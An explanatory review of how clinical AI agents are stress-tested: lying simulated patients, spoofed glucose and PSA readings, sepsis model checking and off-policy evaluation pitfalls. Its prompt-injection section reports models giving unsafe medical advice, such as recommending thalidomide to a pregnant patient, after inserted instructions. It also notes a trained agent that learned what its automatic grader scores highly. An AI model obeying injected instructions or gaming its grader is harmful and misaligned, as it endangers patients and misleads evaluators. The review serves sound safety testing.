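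Some of the rates are also impossible for a group of 1,000 people. AutoAttack's lowest rate, 36.52 percent, would be 365.2 people. Repeated runs or a different number of people could explain this, but the paper mentions neither.

### What holds up

Liu acknowledges several limitations. The data come from a population survey, not a clinic, and the study covers only one prediction task. Real attackers would rarely have full knowledge of the model. Someone would probably notice the largest changes, and the study did not test other defences, such as software that flags unusual inputs. Because of these limitations, the results cannot be read as a forecast of what would happen in a clinic. The acknowledged limitations do not include the missing rerun or the mixture of missed deaths and false alarms.

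The 2018 experiments by Finlayson and colleagues contradict the paper's comparison with medical images. The paper cites their 2019 article for that comparison, but that article reports no success rates.

The study probably still supports the narrower finding that someone who knows the model and can alter the numbers sent to the guesser can change many of its correct predictions, mostly from survival to death. The closest real-world equivalent is an intruder who edits stored records. The study does not show how often a patient could change the prediction by lying, or whether the agent's choice of questions makes this easier.

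Nobody appears to have published a replication by December 2026, and the Liu paper is still in its first version, from August 2025.

### A rerun that would answer the question

The survey already contains the true answers needed for a rerun. Shaham and colleagues have published their code, so a tester could start from the original agent. The tester should train it several times with different random seeds, keep Liu's split by year, and set a threshold on corrected risks before seeing any results.

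If the death rate in the 2010 and 2011 records is close to 4.5 percent, the records include about 2,700 people who died. The tester could pick 1,000 of them and 1,000 survivors at random, whether or not the agent classified them correctly. With groups of that size, the tester could estimate the error rate in each to within about 3 percentage points.

The attacker should not be able to change age, sex or race, and should be able to falsify only answers to questions the agent asks. Where several columns come from one survey question, the false answers should be consistent with each other and count as one lie. For example, someone who falsely reports excellent health should also answer "no" to "very good".

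There are 37 ways to answer eight yes/no questions with at most two lies. Trying them all would take 74,000 short consultations for each trained agent, and varying numerical answers, such as days spent in bed, would add more. This should still be manageable, since each consultation takes only a few passes through two small networks. AutoAttack took an average of 47 seconds per attack in Liu's study. At that speed, attacking 1,000 people at seven values of ε would take about 92 hours if the attacks ran one after another.

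The tester should run four versions on the same people:

| Version | Does the agent choose its questions again? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | Not needed | Ordinary errors |
| Random false answers | Yes | Damage from careless mistakes |
| Worst false answers in the finished record | No | Weakness of the guesser |
| Worst false answers during the consultation | Yes | Weakness of the whole system |

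For each version, the tester should report missed deaths and false alarms separately, with no lies, one lie and two lies. Publishing the code, the trained agents and the result for each person would let others check the work.

Comparing the last two versions would show where the weakness is. If false answers do about as much damage in finished records as in live consultations, the guesser is probably the main problem, and developers could start by making it less sensitive to any single answer. If they do much more damage in live consultations, the false answers are steering the agent away from useful questions, and a stronger guesser would still lack the answers to those questions.

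## Testing agents that talk to patients

A tester can try every pattern of up to two lies on an agent that asks eight yes/no questions. Conversations can't be tested exhaustively, because the agent words its own questions and the patient can answer each one in countless ways. Patients can also mislead without saying anything false, by being vague or leaving something out.

Testers therefore usually have a second language model play the patient. It receives a description of the illness and a script with instructions on what to hide, what to invent and when to give in. The script replaces the permitted set, but it makes the attack budget hard to state, since one invented story may contain four false symptoms. A script written in advance also covers only one attack, and a more skilful liar might do more damage. A third model often grades the result, and mistakes by the simulated patient or the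 grader can make the agent look weaker or stronger than it is.

### Invented symptoms and withheld facts

MedDialBench, a benchmark that Luo and colleagues published in April 2026, compares different kinds of difficult patient. It tests general language models, not agents trained by reinforcement learning to conduct consultations, so it can't show whether such training helps.

Its 85 cases come from clinical skills examinations. For each case, a model listed 8 to 16 facts that the patient could report, such as when a symptom began. The simulated patient behaved in one of 17 ways. In one it cooperated fully, and in ten it showed a single difficult behaviour, such as withholding facts or speaking incoherently, at a moderate or extreme level. In the other six it combined two extreme behaviours. Five doctor models each interviewed every version of every case, producing 85 × 17 × 5 = 7,225 dialogues.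 A doctor model could take up to 20 turns before it had to name a diagnosis.

The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses with four kinds of patient. The last column is a ratio explained below.

| Doctor model | Average turns, cooperative patient | Cooperative | Withholds facts | Invents symptoms | Does both | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 82.4 | 74.1 | 63.5 | 47.1 | 0.82 |
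| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4 | 77.6 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 29.4 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.2 | 74.1 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 38.8 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.9 | 90.6 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 52.9 | 1.04 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 12.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 49.4 | 32.9 | 0.73 |

Accuracy fell by 18.8 to 30.6 percentage points when patients invented symptoms and by 5.9 to 14.1 points when they withheld information. Gemini was the most accurate with cooperative patients but lost the most accuracy when patients invented symptoms.

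Small differences in these figures may be due to chance, because each doctor model had only one conversation per case with each kind of patient. Claude, for example, diagnosed six more cases correctly with vague patients than with cooperative ones. Withholding changed Qwen's result by only five cases.

Asking more questions recovered some of the withheld facts. When the patient both withheld facts and tried to dominate the conversation, the share of facts the doctor models obtained fell by 12 to 14 points for the two that asked the most questions and by 16 to 18 points for the two that asked the fewest. More questions did not help in the same way when the patient invented symptoms. The share of true facts obtained fell by only 6 points on average, but accuracy fell by 22.4 points because the models also accepted the invented symptoms as true.

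The scripts explain part of this contrast. Luo and colleagues print a withholding script in which the patient hides 9 of 15 facts but reveals them if the doctor asks directly, explains why they matter and is reassuring. Persistence works on this patient because the script was written that way, but someone determined to avoid admission might never give in. The "fabricating" scripts also vary, with the patient inventing new symptoms in some but only contradicting or exaggerating real ones in another.

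A well-chosen question could sometimes lead to the right diagnosis even when the patient gave a false story. In one case, a patient having a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic drug denied real symptoms and invented a headache and a sore neck, which suggested meningitis. Claude asked about medication, learned about the drug and made the right diagnosis, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 never asked about medication. Luo and colleagues recommend checking what patients say against examinations, laboratory results or health records. An agent that can order tests, like the one built by Zhan and colleagues, could do this during the consultation.

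### When a patient both hides and invents

To find out whether two behaviours do more damage together than their separate effects predict, Luo and colleagues calculated an observed-to-expected ratio:

O/E = (accuracy with both × accuracy with neither) / (accuracy with the first alone × accuracy with the second alone)

Invention alone reduced Claude's accuracy from 77.6 to 55.3 percent, or 71 percent of its original level. Withholding alone reduced it to 68.2 percent, or 88 percent of the original. If the effects were independent, accuracy with both would be 77.6 × 0.71 × 0.88, or about 48.6 percent. It was actually 29.4 percent, which gives a ratio of 29.4/48.6 = 0.60. A ratio below 1 means that the combination did more damage than independent effects would.

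The ratio for this pair averaged 0.81, compared with averages between 0.97 and 1.09 for the three pairs that did not involve invention. Luo and colleagues describe the ratios for pairs with invention as consistently below 1, but Gemini's ratio for this pair was 1.04.

In one case, a 59-year-old man had a harmless inner-ear condition that causes brief vertigo when the head moves. All five models diagnosed it when he only exaggerated and contradicted himself, and also when he only withheld facts. When he did both, overstating how long the attack had lasted and hiding that moving his head had set it off, four of the five diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke. That diagnosis was reasonable given what he told them, so the main problem was false evidence, not faulty reasoning. The fifth model, Qwen, reached the right diagnosis by asking whether the vertigo had started when he rolled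 over in bed.

### Cases chosen because a model solved them

Luo and colleagues started with 107 cases and kept the 85 that at least one of the five doctor models had diagnosed correctly with a cooperative patient. This removed cases that none of the models could diagnose by conversation alone, but it may also have inflated the baseline. They don't say whether the consultations used to choose the cases also supplied the baseline figures.

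Suppose they did, and suppose each model has a 10 percent chance of diagnosing a certain kind of hard case. At least one of the five models would diagnose 41 percent of such cases, and those cases stay in the benchmark. The average success rate on them is 0.10/0.41, or 24 percent, in the consultations used to select them. In a second round with the same cooperative patients, it would fall to 10 percent. A tester who used difficult patients in the second round would wrongly attribute the 14-point drop to the patients' behavior.

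This can't explain why invention did more damage than withholding, because both were compared with the same baseline. A tester can avoid the problem by using one set of consultations to choose the cases and another to measure the baseline.

### An agent trained on difficult patients

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent for consultations. They started with the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash and had it practise on simulated patients. An episode could last up to 60 dialogue turns, plus eight actions such as submitting a diagnosis or a treatment plan.

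Most of the roughly 57,000 training cases were routine. In about 5,000, the patient held back one decisive fact. For example, a woman with swollen lips would say she took "a blood pressure pill" but would name the drug, which had caused the swelling, only if the agent asked.

Another 2,583 cases, 2 percent of the training mix, were adversarial and covered nine categories, including concealed emergencies, unsafe requests for drugs, signs of abuse, mental health crises and attempts to manipulate the agent. The patient gave in after one direct question at the easiest level, but at the hardest kept up the deception for several turns and gave in only to persistent, empathetic questioning.

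The reward was a clinical score from 0 to 3 minus a penalty from 0 to 3. Management of the case made up three-ninths of the clinical score, diagnosis two-ninths, and history-taking, communication, documentation and conversational style one-ninth each. In adversarial cases, the penalty was 3 for missing a warning sign and 3 for underestimating the urgency of the case. A consultation that earned the equivalent of 4 out of 5 on everything would score 2.25, and one missed warning sign would reduce this to −0.75. Because the total penalty could not exceed 3, an agent that had already missed a warning sign lost nothing more by also underestimating the urgency.

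The agent ran several consultations for each case, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, another language model, graded them. Training then made the agent's choices in the higher-scoring consultations more likely. Liévin and colleagues then compared the trained agent with the original model on 200 new adversarial cases.

| Result in adversarial cases | Original model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis (at least 4 out of 5) | 81.0% | 88.0% |
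| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Missed an essential question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Recommended something harmful for this patient | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Judged the case less urgent than it was | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The share of cases with a missed warning sign fell by 31 percent, but the trained agent still missed a warning sign in 63 of the 200 cases. Its judgement of urgency did not improve.

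These figures do not measure how much damage the patients' behaviour did, which would require running the same cases with honest patients, as MedDialBench did. On a separate set of 200 ordinary cases, the share of good diagnoses rose from 86.4 to 88.4 percent, but those patients had different illnesses.

In a blinded comparison of 97 pairs of consultations, clinicians preferred the trained agent in 87.6 percent of cases and the original model in 10.3 percent. They rated the agent's treatment plan as safer in 42.3 percent of cases and less safe in 3.1 percent. These cases came from a different collection, written with clinicians, so the comparison is evidence that the agent conducts better consultations, but it does not verify the figures for adversarial cases.

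### Would the gains hold against other attackers?

The new adversarial cases came from the same software as the training cases, covered the same nine categories and used the same grading rules. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that the results mainly show the agent learned what its training rewarded, and they treat tests on outside cases as their main evidence. On two sets of cases from the AgentClinic benchmark, accuracy rose by 4.2 and 6.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Those tests measure how well an agent gathers information rather than its resistance to lies.

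In the experiments with simulated robots, robust training sometimes failed against a stronger attacker, and the same could happen with agents that talk to patients. In *ResidencyRL*, even the most deceptive patients eventually told the truth when asked the right questions. The agent may therefore have learned to keep asking until the patient admits the truth, which would not work on a patient who never does.

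A developer could test this by leaving one of the nine categories out of training and measuring the agent's performance on it. The developer could also use a different language model to play the patient, or train the simulated patient to find stories that fool this agent.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up. The researchers trained an agent to conduct first psychiatric interviews and tested it on 256 adversarial presentations based on risks that expert panels had identified. The share in which the agent underestimated the urgency of a safety risk fell from 30.5 to 12.9 percent, and missed warning signs fell from 10.9 to 6.2 percent. Many of the remaining failures were omissions, such as not asking the questions that would reveal a hidden crisis. A filter that checks the agent's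 messages for harmful content can't catch these omissions, because the agent hasn't written anything harmful.

In interviews with psychiatrists playing patients, the trained agent took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the original model. Some of the improvement may come just from asking more questions. A tester could check this by instructing the original model to continue for as many turns. Sixty turns may also be too many for someone in distress.

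The reward can also push an agent to decide too early. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small language model on three simulated tasks, one of which was to diagnose the cause of acute symptoms. When they rewarded only the final decision, average scores often rose, but the agent sometimes learned to decide after a single question. Adding a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty worked better on the diagnostic task. The test set for that task had only two high-risk cases, so it provides weak evidence about emergencies. Murphy and Saenz did not study lying, but a patient can mislead an agent that asks only one question by answering it falsely.

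### Instructions inserted into the conversation

People other than the patient can also tamper with a conversation. In *prompt injection*, an attacker adds text to a language model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. Malicious software in a patient's browser could do this without the patient noticing.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested each of three small commercial models in 12 medical scenarios, running each scenario three times with inserted instructions and three times without. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 dialogues with inserted instructions and 4 of the 108 without. The unsafe advice persisted two turns later, after a question about safety, in 75 of the 108 dialogues with inserted instructions (69.4 percent).

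A smaller test used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, three leading models of the time. They recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 attacked dialogues and none of 15 normal ones. These results may not hold for newer models.

The main dialogues followed a fixed six-turn plan, so the study measured the advice and not the choice of questions. For a consultation agent, a tester should also check whether inserted text makes it skip questions or stop early. The tester should report these results separately from those for lying patients because the defences differ: software can try to block inserted instructions, but a false symptom looks like an ordinary part of a medical conversation.

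### Model graders

Grading thousands of conversations by hand is expensive, so most of these studies used language models as graders. Luo and colleagues compared two graders on 220 dialogues using *kappa*, a measure of agreement that is 0 if graders agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.88 for whether the diagnosis was correct, but only 0.47 for whether false information had caused the error. The accuracy figures are therefore more reliable than counts of errors caused by false information. Two models can agree and both be wrong, so clinicians need to check a sample of the grades.

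The choice of grader can change which system looks safest. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested 13 models against prompt injection and counted serious harm separately from all successful attacks. They ranked the models by how often instructions hidden in reference documents led to serious harm. The ranking from one replacement grader had a correlation of 0.86 with the original, but the ranking from another had a correlation of only 0.46.

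The benchmark's main grader also returned a usable grade only 72.8 percent of the time on attacked inputs. The benchmark counts the other 27.2 percent as unsafe. This is cautious, but a model can get a worse score because the grader failed. A tester should report unusable grades separately and show the results with and without them.

An agent can also learn to produce what its grader scores highly. In *ResidencyRL*, clinicians did not prefer the trained agent in 12 of 97 comparisons. In those 12, the automatic grader still scored it higher by a median of 0.31 points on a five-point scale. Liévin and colleagues attribute this bias to training the agent against similar graders. Schmidgall and colleagues used a grader from a different company to check their results on 127 ordinary interviews, and the trained agent still scored higher. This makes it less likely that the agent had only learned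 what one family of models scores highly.

### Simulated patients and real ones

If a simulated patient doesn't tell the lies in its script, the agent being tested will look more robust than it is. Before running MedDialBench, Luo and colleagues gave four models a patient script with nine instructions, such as hiding night sweats at first and later contradicting the timeline. Claude Opus 4.5 followed all nine, and the others followed six, five and two. If a simulator tells its planned lie in only half of the consultations, a lie that lowers accuracy by 22 points will appear to lower it by 11.

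They chose Claude Opus 4.5 and later checked 100 dialogues. In 94.3 percent of the dialogues with a difficult patient, the model showed every behaviour it was supposed to. A tester should report this percentage for each kind of attack. The main result should include the failed dialogues, and a second analysis should leave them out.

A simulator can follow its script and still be unrealistic. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated patients with depression, cites Naous and colleagues' finding that overly cooperative simulated users can inflate a system's performance. Luo and colleagues cite a trial by Bean and colleagues in which language models were 94.9 percent accurate on their own but 34.5 percent accurate when real people used them. Those people were not instructed to deceive anyone, so a simulated "cooperative" patient may be much easier to deal with than an honest human one.

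Clinicians judged 99 of 100 simulated cases in *ResidencyRL* to be realistic, but a conversation that seems realistic can still contain an unusual combination of answers. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire, and found that their answers to individual questions differed. This difference matters for an agent that chooses its next question based on individual answers.

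Privacy makes real conversations hard to obtain, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with human actors, which it acknowledges are an imperfect standard. Schmidgall and colleagues had 32 psychiatrists play the patients, partly to avoid exposing real patients to an untested system, and had 15 others grade the transcripts. The psychiatrists playing patients could judge whether the agent had interviewed them well enough to get an honest answer, but real patients may not respond to good interviewing in the same way.

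A tester could run thousands of conversations with simulated patients and repeat a random sample with actors who follow the same scripts. Each actor should play both the honest and the dishonest version of a case. If lies lower accuracy by 20 points with simulated patients and 35 with actors, the tester should not use the simulated figure to estimate how much human liars can lower accuracy.

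## Testing agents that recommend treatment

When a false reading leads an agent to give the wrong dose, that dose alters the patient's next true reading, which alters the next dose. To measure the damage, a tester must estimate how a patient would have responded, using either a simulator or the records of past patients. Both are least reliable for the unusual doses that an attack produces.

### From a false reading to a wrong dose and back

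Suppose an insulin agent aims for a blood glucose of 110 mg/dL. The figures here are invented. Without insulin, the patient's glucose rises by 40 mg/dL per step. A dose does nothing for one step, then lowers glucose by 10 mg/dL per unit during the next. When the reading is 110, the agent gives 4 units, which cancels the rise. It gives one unit more for every 20 mg/dL above 110 and one fewer for every 20 below. The sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high for four steps, then reads correctly again.

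| Step | True glucose | Sensor reading | Dose (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 150 | 6 |
| 2 | 110 | 150 | 6 |
| 3 | 90 | 130 | 5 |
| 4 | 70 | 110 | 4 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 85 | 85 | 2.75 |
| 8 | 110 | 110 | 4 |

At step 4 the reading is exactly on target, so the agent gives a normal dose to a patient whose glucose is really 70, the usual lower limit of the safe range. The sensor recovers at step 5 and the agent immediately cuts the dose, but the insulin from step 4 keeps the patient's glucose at 60 for another step.

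Testing this attack by editing a finished recording would overestimate the extra insulin the agent gives. In a recording of a normal run, every reading is 110 mg/dL. Adding 40 to four of them makes the agent give 6 units each time, or 8 more in total than in the normal run, which suggests that glucose would fall by 80 mg/dL to a dangerous 30. In the live run, the agent gives only 5 extra units because the true glucose falls, which lowers the later readings.

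The tester also has to measure the true glucose. *Time in range* is the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. If the sensor never recovered, all eight readings would be between 100 and 150, so the time in range calculated from them would be 100 percent, even though the true glucose would be below 70 at three of the eight steps.

### Random errors, worst-case errors and changed patients

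The same agent responds very differently to other disturbances.

| Disturbance | Lowest true glucose |
|---|---|
| Four readings, alternately 40 too high and 40 too low | 90 |
| Four readings, each 40 too high | 60 |
| Four readings, all stuck at 150 | 30 |
| Correct readings, but each unit now lowers glucose by 15 instead of 10 | 65 |

If an attacker can change four glucose readings by at most 40 each, the *worst-case error* for low glucose is to make all four read 40 too high. A test with random errors of the same size would usually miss this case, because random errors tend to go in both directions and largely cancel out.

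The stuck sensor does more damage because its reading doesn't fall when the patient's glucose does, so the agent never corrects itself. The error grows from 40 to 80, so a tester who limited every error to 40 would leave out an ordinary kind of sensor failure.

In the last row, the *patient's dynamics* (how the body responds to treatment) have changed. Illness or exercise can cause this change without any attacker. Software that looks for false readings can't detect it, because every reading is true.

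*KnowSafe* (2023), a study of simulated insulin delivery, included both shifted and stuck readings. The researchers combined 3 start times, 3 durations, 7 starting glucose levels and 14 fault settings, for 882 runs per simulated patient and 17,640 across all 20 patients. They drew the start times and durations at random from a few options, so they sampled possible faults rather than searching for the most harmful one.

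### Insulin: a controller with a failing sensor

An *artificial pancreas* links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a controller that sets the dose. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained such a controller, RL4BG, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*. Existing systems needed the user to announce each meal accurately, but RL4BG infers meals from the glucose readings. This is convenient, but it may also make false readings more dangerous, because a false rise could look like a meal.

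Given correct readings, RL4BG roughly halved a standard measure of glucose risk in 30 simulated patients, from 8.34 with a conventional controller to 4.24, and cut the total time with low glucose from 4,610 days to 6.

In *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2024), Chang, Krish and Rahmati tested RL4BG with two kinds of sensor malfunction, either of which could come from a natural fault or an attacker. The first, which they call denial of service, represents the worst failure of the sensor. The second consists of subtle manipulations that are harder to notice and last longer. They concluded that this class of controllers may be vulnerable, and in an updated account, *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2026), that it is vulnerable. In both papers, they called for training that makes such controllers robust to attack.

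To show a clinic how much worse a fault makes the controller, a tester should report time in range and the number, depth and length of low-glucose events, with and without the fault, for the same simulated patients. These should be absolute figures, because RL4BG produces so little low glucose without a fault that ratios would mislead. If Fox and colleagues' totals cover all of their 2.1 million simulated hours, RL4BG's 6 days of low glucose are 0.007 percent of the time, and the conventional controller's 4,610 days are 5.3 percent. A fault that made low glucose ten times as common would still leave RL4BG far below the conventional controller's figure with a working sensor.

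A developer can also put protections around a controller instead of retraining it. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) described such a design in *GlucOS*. They tried it with seven people and in simulation, and reported that it stayed safe under attack. Such designs are hard to compare because the field has no specific framework for evaluating their security, according to the review *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025).

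### Prostate cancer: a blood marker that is 20 percent off

Sensor faults can harm a person with diabetes within hours, whereas a misleading test result in cancer treatment may take months to do damage. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of abiraterone, a drug for advanced prostate cancer, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*. Continuous treatment kills the cells that respond to the drug and leaves resistant cells to grow without competition. *Adaptive therapy* pauses the drug so that some of the sensitive cells survive and hold the resistant ones back.

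Doctors can't count either kind of cell, so they use prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker of the total amount of tumour. A rule called AT50 pauses the drug when PSA falls below half its starting value and resumes it when PSA returns to the starting value. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, the median time until the cancer progressed was more than twice as long under AT50 as in a comparison group on continuous treatment.

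Xie and colleagues trained an agent to decide each month whether to give the drug, based on the full history of PSA results and treatments. They tested it on 1,000 simulated patients and defined progression as a tumour at least 20 percent larger than at the start. They then added a random error of up to about 20 percent, in either direction, to every PSA result. The table gives the average months without progression. A patient counts as harmed if the cancer progressed more than three months earlier than it would have under continuous treatment.

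| Treatment rule | Accurate PSA | PSA with errors | Harmed, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 15.81 | – |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 16.46 | 43.8% |
| Learned, ordinary training | 50.35 | 32.96 | 14.4% |
| Learned, trained with random errors | 45.94 | 44.49 | 2.0% |

The errors removed half of the ordinary agent's gain over continuous treatment and nearly all of AT50's. Training with errors preserved most of the gain, but reduced it by 4.4 months when PSA was accurate. A hospital with a very reliable laboratory might prefer the ordinary agent.

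Errors of this size are realistic, because two PSA results from the same person have to differ by about 19 percent before a doctor can distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. The errors also defeat a safety rule that Xie and colleagues took from the trial and applied to every policy. The rule restarts the drug when PSA returns to its starting value. If a tumour is 20 percent larger than at the start and the result is 18 percent too low, PSA appears to be 2 percent below its starting value, so the rule does not restart the drug even though the cancer has already progressed.

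The errors were random and independent from month to month, so this was not an adversarial test. An agent that uses earlier results can average out some independent errors, but not a series of results that are all too low. A false starting value would also cause a consistent error, because the agent receives each result as a ratio to that value. An attacker could therefore do more damage than these figures show.

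Xie and colleagues used an adversary to change how the simulated cancer behaved. They prepared 32 variants of the disease, which differed in growth rates and in how strongly the two kinds of cell competed. A learned adversary, trained separately against each policy, chose the most damaging variant in some or all months.

| Treatment rule | Expected disease | Random variant each month | Adversary chooses in a quarter of months | Adversary chooses every month |
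|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 16.11 | 15.68 | 12.72 |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 19.04 | 17.92 | 11.65 |
| Learned, ordinary training | 50.35 | 45.74 | 39.12 | 17.46 |
| Learned, trained on changing disease | 48.77 | 53.31 | 46.57 | 23.26 |

Training on changing disease reduced the agent's result by only 1.6 months when the disease behaved as expected. The agent did even better with random variants because, on average, these suppressed the resistant cells more strongly. With PSA errors, however, it averaged 38.65 months, well below the 44.49 of the agent trained on such errors, so robustness to one kind of disturbance carried over only partly to the other. Xie and colleagues did not report a test that combined the two, though a real patient could easily have both an unusual tumour and an inaccurate PSA result.

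### Sepsis: hazards and exact probabilities

In 2022, Festor and colleagues checked the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment agent, for four hazardous decisions. No simulator was good enough to explore the agent's safety limits. Its small advantage over doctors was statistically significant for three of the hazards but not the fourth.

A tester who counts these hazards in an attack test has to use the patient's true condition. Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 50, low enough to need treatment, but the monitor shows 80. The agent may then recommend no treatment, and a hazard check that uses the monitor's reading will not flag it. A safety filter that uses the same reading would also miss it.

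In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used *model checking*, which calculates the exact probability of an outcome over every possible course of events in a model. The model, a public benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records, groups patients' conditions into 716 states and allows 25 treatments, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels.

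The best policy in this model gives a survival rate of 87.51 percent, and the worst gives 63.3 percent. An attacker who controls everything the agent sees can only make it choose among the same 25 treatments, so modelled survival can't fall below 63.3 percent. An attack could therefore lower the best policy's survival rate by at most about 24 percentage points. Calculating this limit doesn't require a search for attacks, but the limit is only as accurate as the model.

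Model checking can also show which bad outcomes no agent could prevent. At least 52.7 percent of the modelled patients reach a state of low blood pressure under any policy. A tester who counted all of these cases as damage from an attack would greatly exaggerate the attack's effect.

Gross then trained an agent that reached the optimum of 87.51 percent. The agent relied mainly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, a weakness that its score did not reveal. This was the most influential input in 93.4 percent of states, ahead of every measure of the patient's current condition. In the model, past doses are correlated with the patient's condition, so relying on them does not lower the agent's score. In a hospital, the recorded dose might be wrong because a nurse entered a bag of fluid late or an intruder changed the entry. Testers should therefore start with this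 input. Gross notes that the software can test the effect of false observations, but did not run such a test in this study.

### Why past records can't settle the question

Hospital records show what happened after doctors' decisions. A tester needs to know what would have happened after the decisions of an agent with false inputs. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate this by giving more weight to past cases in which the doctor happened to do what the agent would do. For a single decision, the *importance weight* of a past case is:

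weight = (probability that the agent gives the recorded treatment) / (probability that doctors gave it)

Suppose the records contain 100 patients with low blood pressure. The agent recommends the standard dose for all of them when the readings are correct. An attack then makes their blood pressure look normal, and the agent recommends no treatment.

| Doctors' treatment | Patients | Survived | Weight, correct readings | Weight, under attack |
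|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 80 | 64 | 1/0.80 = 1.25 | 0 |
| High dose | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| No treatment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/0.02 = 50 |
| *Estimated survival* | | | *64 × 1.25/100 = 80%* | *2 × 50/100 = 100%* |

By this estimate, the attack improves survival. But the estimate is based on two patients, and it would have been 50 percent if one of them had died. If the attack instead led to a dose that no doctor ever gave, every weight would be zero and estimated survival would be 0 percent, even though there would be no evidence about whether patients survive at that dose.

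A tester can detect the problem from the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 80 with correct readings and 2 under attack. Confidence intervals may not show the problem. Testers often calculate them by drawing many new samples from the same records, as Festor and colleagues did 2,000 times. In this example, if the tester divides by the total weight, every sample that includes at least one of the two untreated patients gives 100 percent. The interval has no width because resampling cannot produce an untreated patient who died.

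The two untreated patients were probably not typical either. In the records that Festor and colleagues used, doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill, which can make withholding treatment look safe. An attack that makes the agent withhold treatment from everyone would also affect the sickest patients.

Longer treatments make the problem worse because the weights for each decision are multiplied together. Suppose doctors would choose the agent's treatment half the time at each of ten steps. About one record in 1,024 would match the agent at all ten steps, or roughly 17 out of 17,000. If a false reading at one step makes the agent choose a treatment that doctors give only 5 percent of the time, fewer than two records would match.

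A tester can also get the weights wrong by altering the record before looking up what doctors did. If the false reading shows normal blood pressure, the tester would look up patients whose blood pressure really is normal. Doctors rarely treat those patients, who usually do well, so the attack would look harmless. The numerator of each weight should use the false reading, because the agent sees it, and the denominator should use the patient's true condition, because the doctors saw it.

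Other methods predict the outcome of each treatment with a statistical model, or combine such a model with weights. Zhao recommends using at least two kinds of method where possible. Agreement between them is only a partial check because they can share the same false assumptions. Zhao also recommends reporting the effective sample size and the share of decisions that the records can't reliably support. In an attack test, the tester should report that share separately for the attacked agent. If it rises from 5 percent to 60 percent under attack, the tester can't use the records to determine how much harm the attack does.

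Such an estimate also depends on how the reward is defined. Festor and colleagues estimated a value of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the version retrained to avoid hazards, and 0 for doctors. The retrained agent's lower value doesn't show that its treatment was worse, because its reward included new penalties.

### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can predict the result of any dose, including one that no doctor has given. Glucose control is unusual in having simulators that Fox and colleagues considered credible. But an attack pushes simulated patients into extreme conditions, where developers have the least data to check the simulator against. Zhao recommends checking the simulator's predictions for the courses of treatment that the tested policy would produce. For an attack on insulin dosing, this means checking how well the simulator predicts severe low blood glucose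 and recovery from it, as well as ordinary days.

A simulator learned from patient records can reproduce the confounding in those records. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) reports an experiment with simulated patients whose controller gave more insulin when glucose was high or rising. In the resulting records, higher insulin delivery was followed by higher glucose (correlation about 0.45). When the researchers changed the insulin themselves, more insulin lowered glucose (correlation about −0.9). A simulator that learned the first pattern would predict that an insulin overdose raises glucose, so an attack that would cause dangerous lows in patients would appear to cause highs.

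Simulated patients may also be too similar to each other. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight safety-focused training methods on simulated patients with diabetes. Agents that did well on the patients they had trained with often broke safety limits on new ones.

Xie and colleagues trained the prostate agent on about a million simulated patients, all generated from 32 real ones. To check whether this mattered, they trained other agents on a much broader population built without those 32. When they tested both sets of agents on the 32 patients, the results differed by at most 1.63 months. This is good evidence that the choice of training patients mattered little, but both populations followed the same equations. Those equations assume that PSA tracks tumour size, whereas in some real patients scans show progression without a rise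 in PSA. A test with a second simulator that uses different equations would show whether the result depends on such assumptions.

Even with the right equations, the choice of outcome can decide the result. Xie and colleagues also tried a definition under which a tumour's growth counts as progression only if it happens during treatment. The learned agent's lead over AT50 then fell from about 21 months to about one, with averages of 53.79 and 52.60 months. A rule that withheld the drug whenever allowed did exactly as well as the learned agent. If a false PSA result let a tumour grow during a pause in treatment, a tester using this definition would count no harm.

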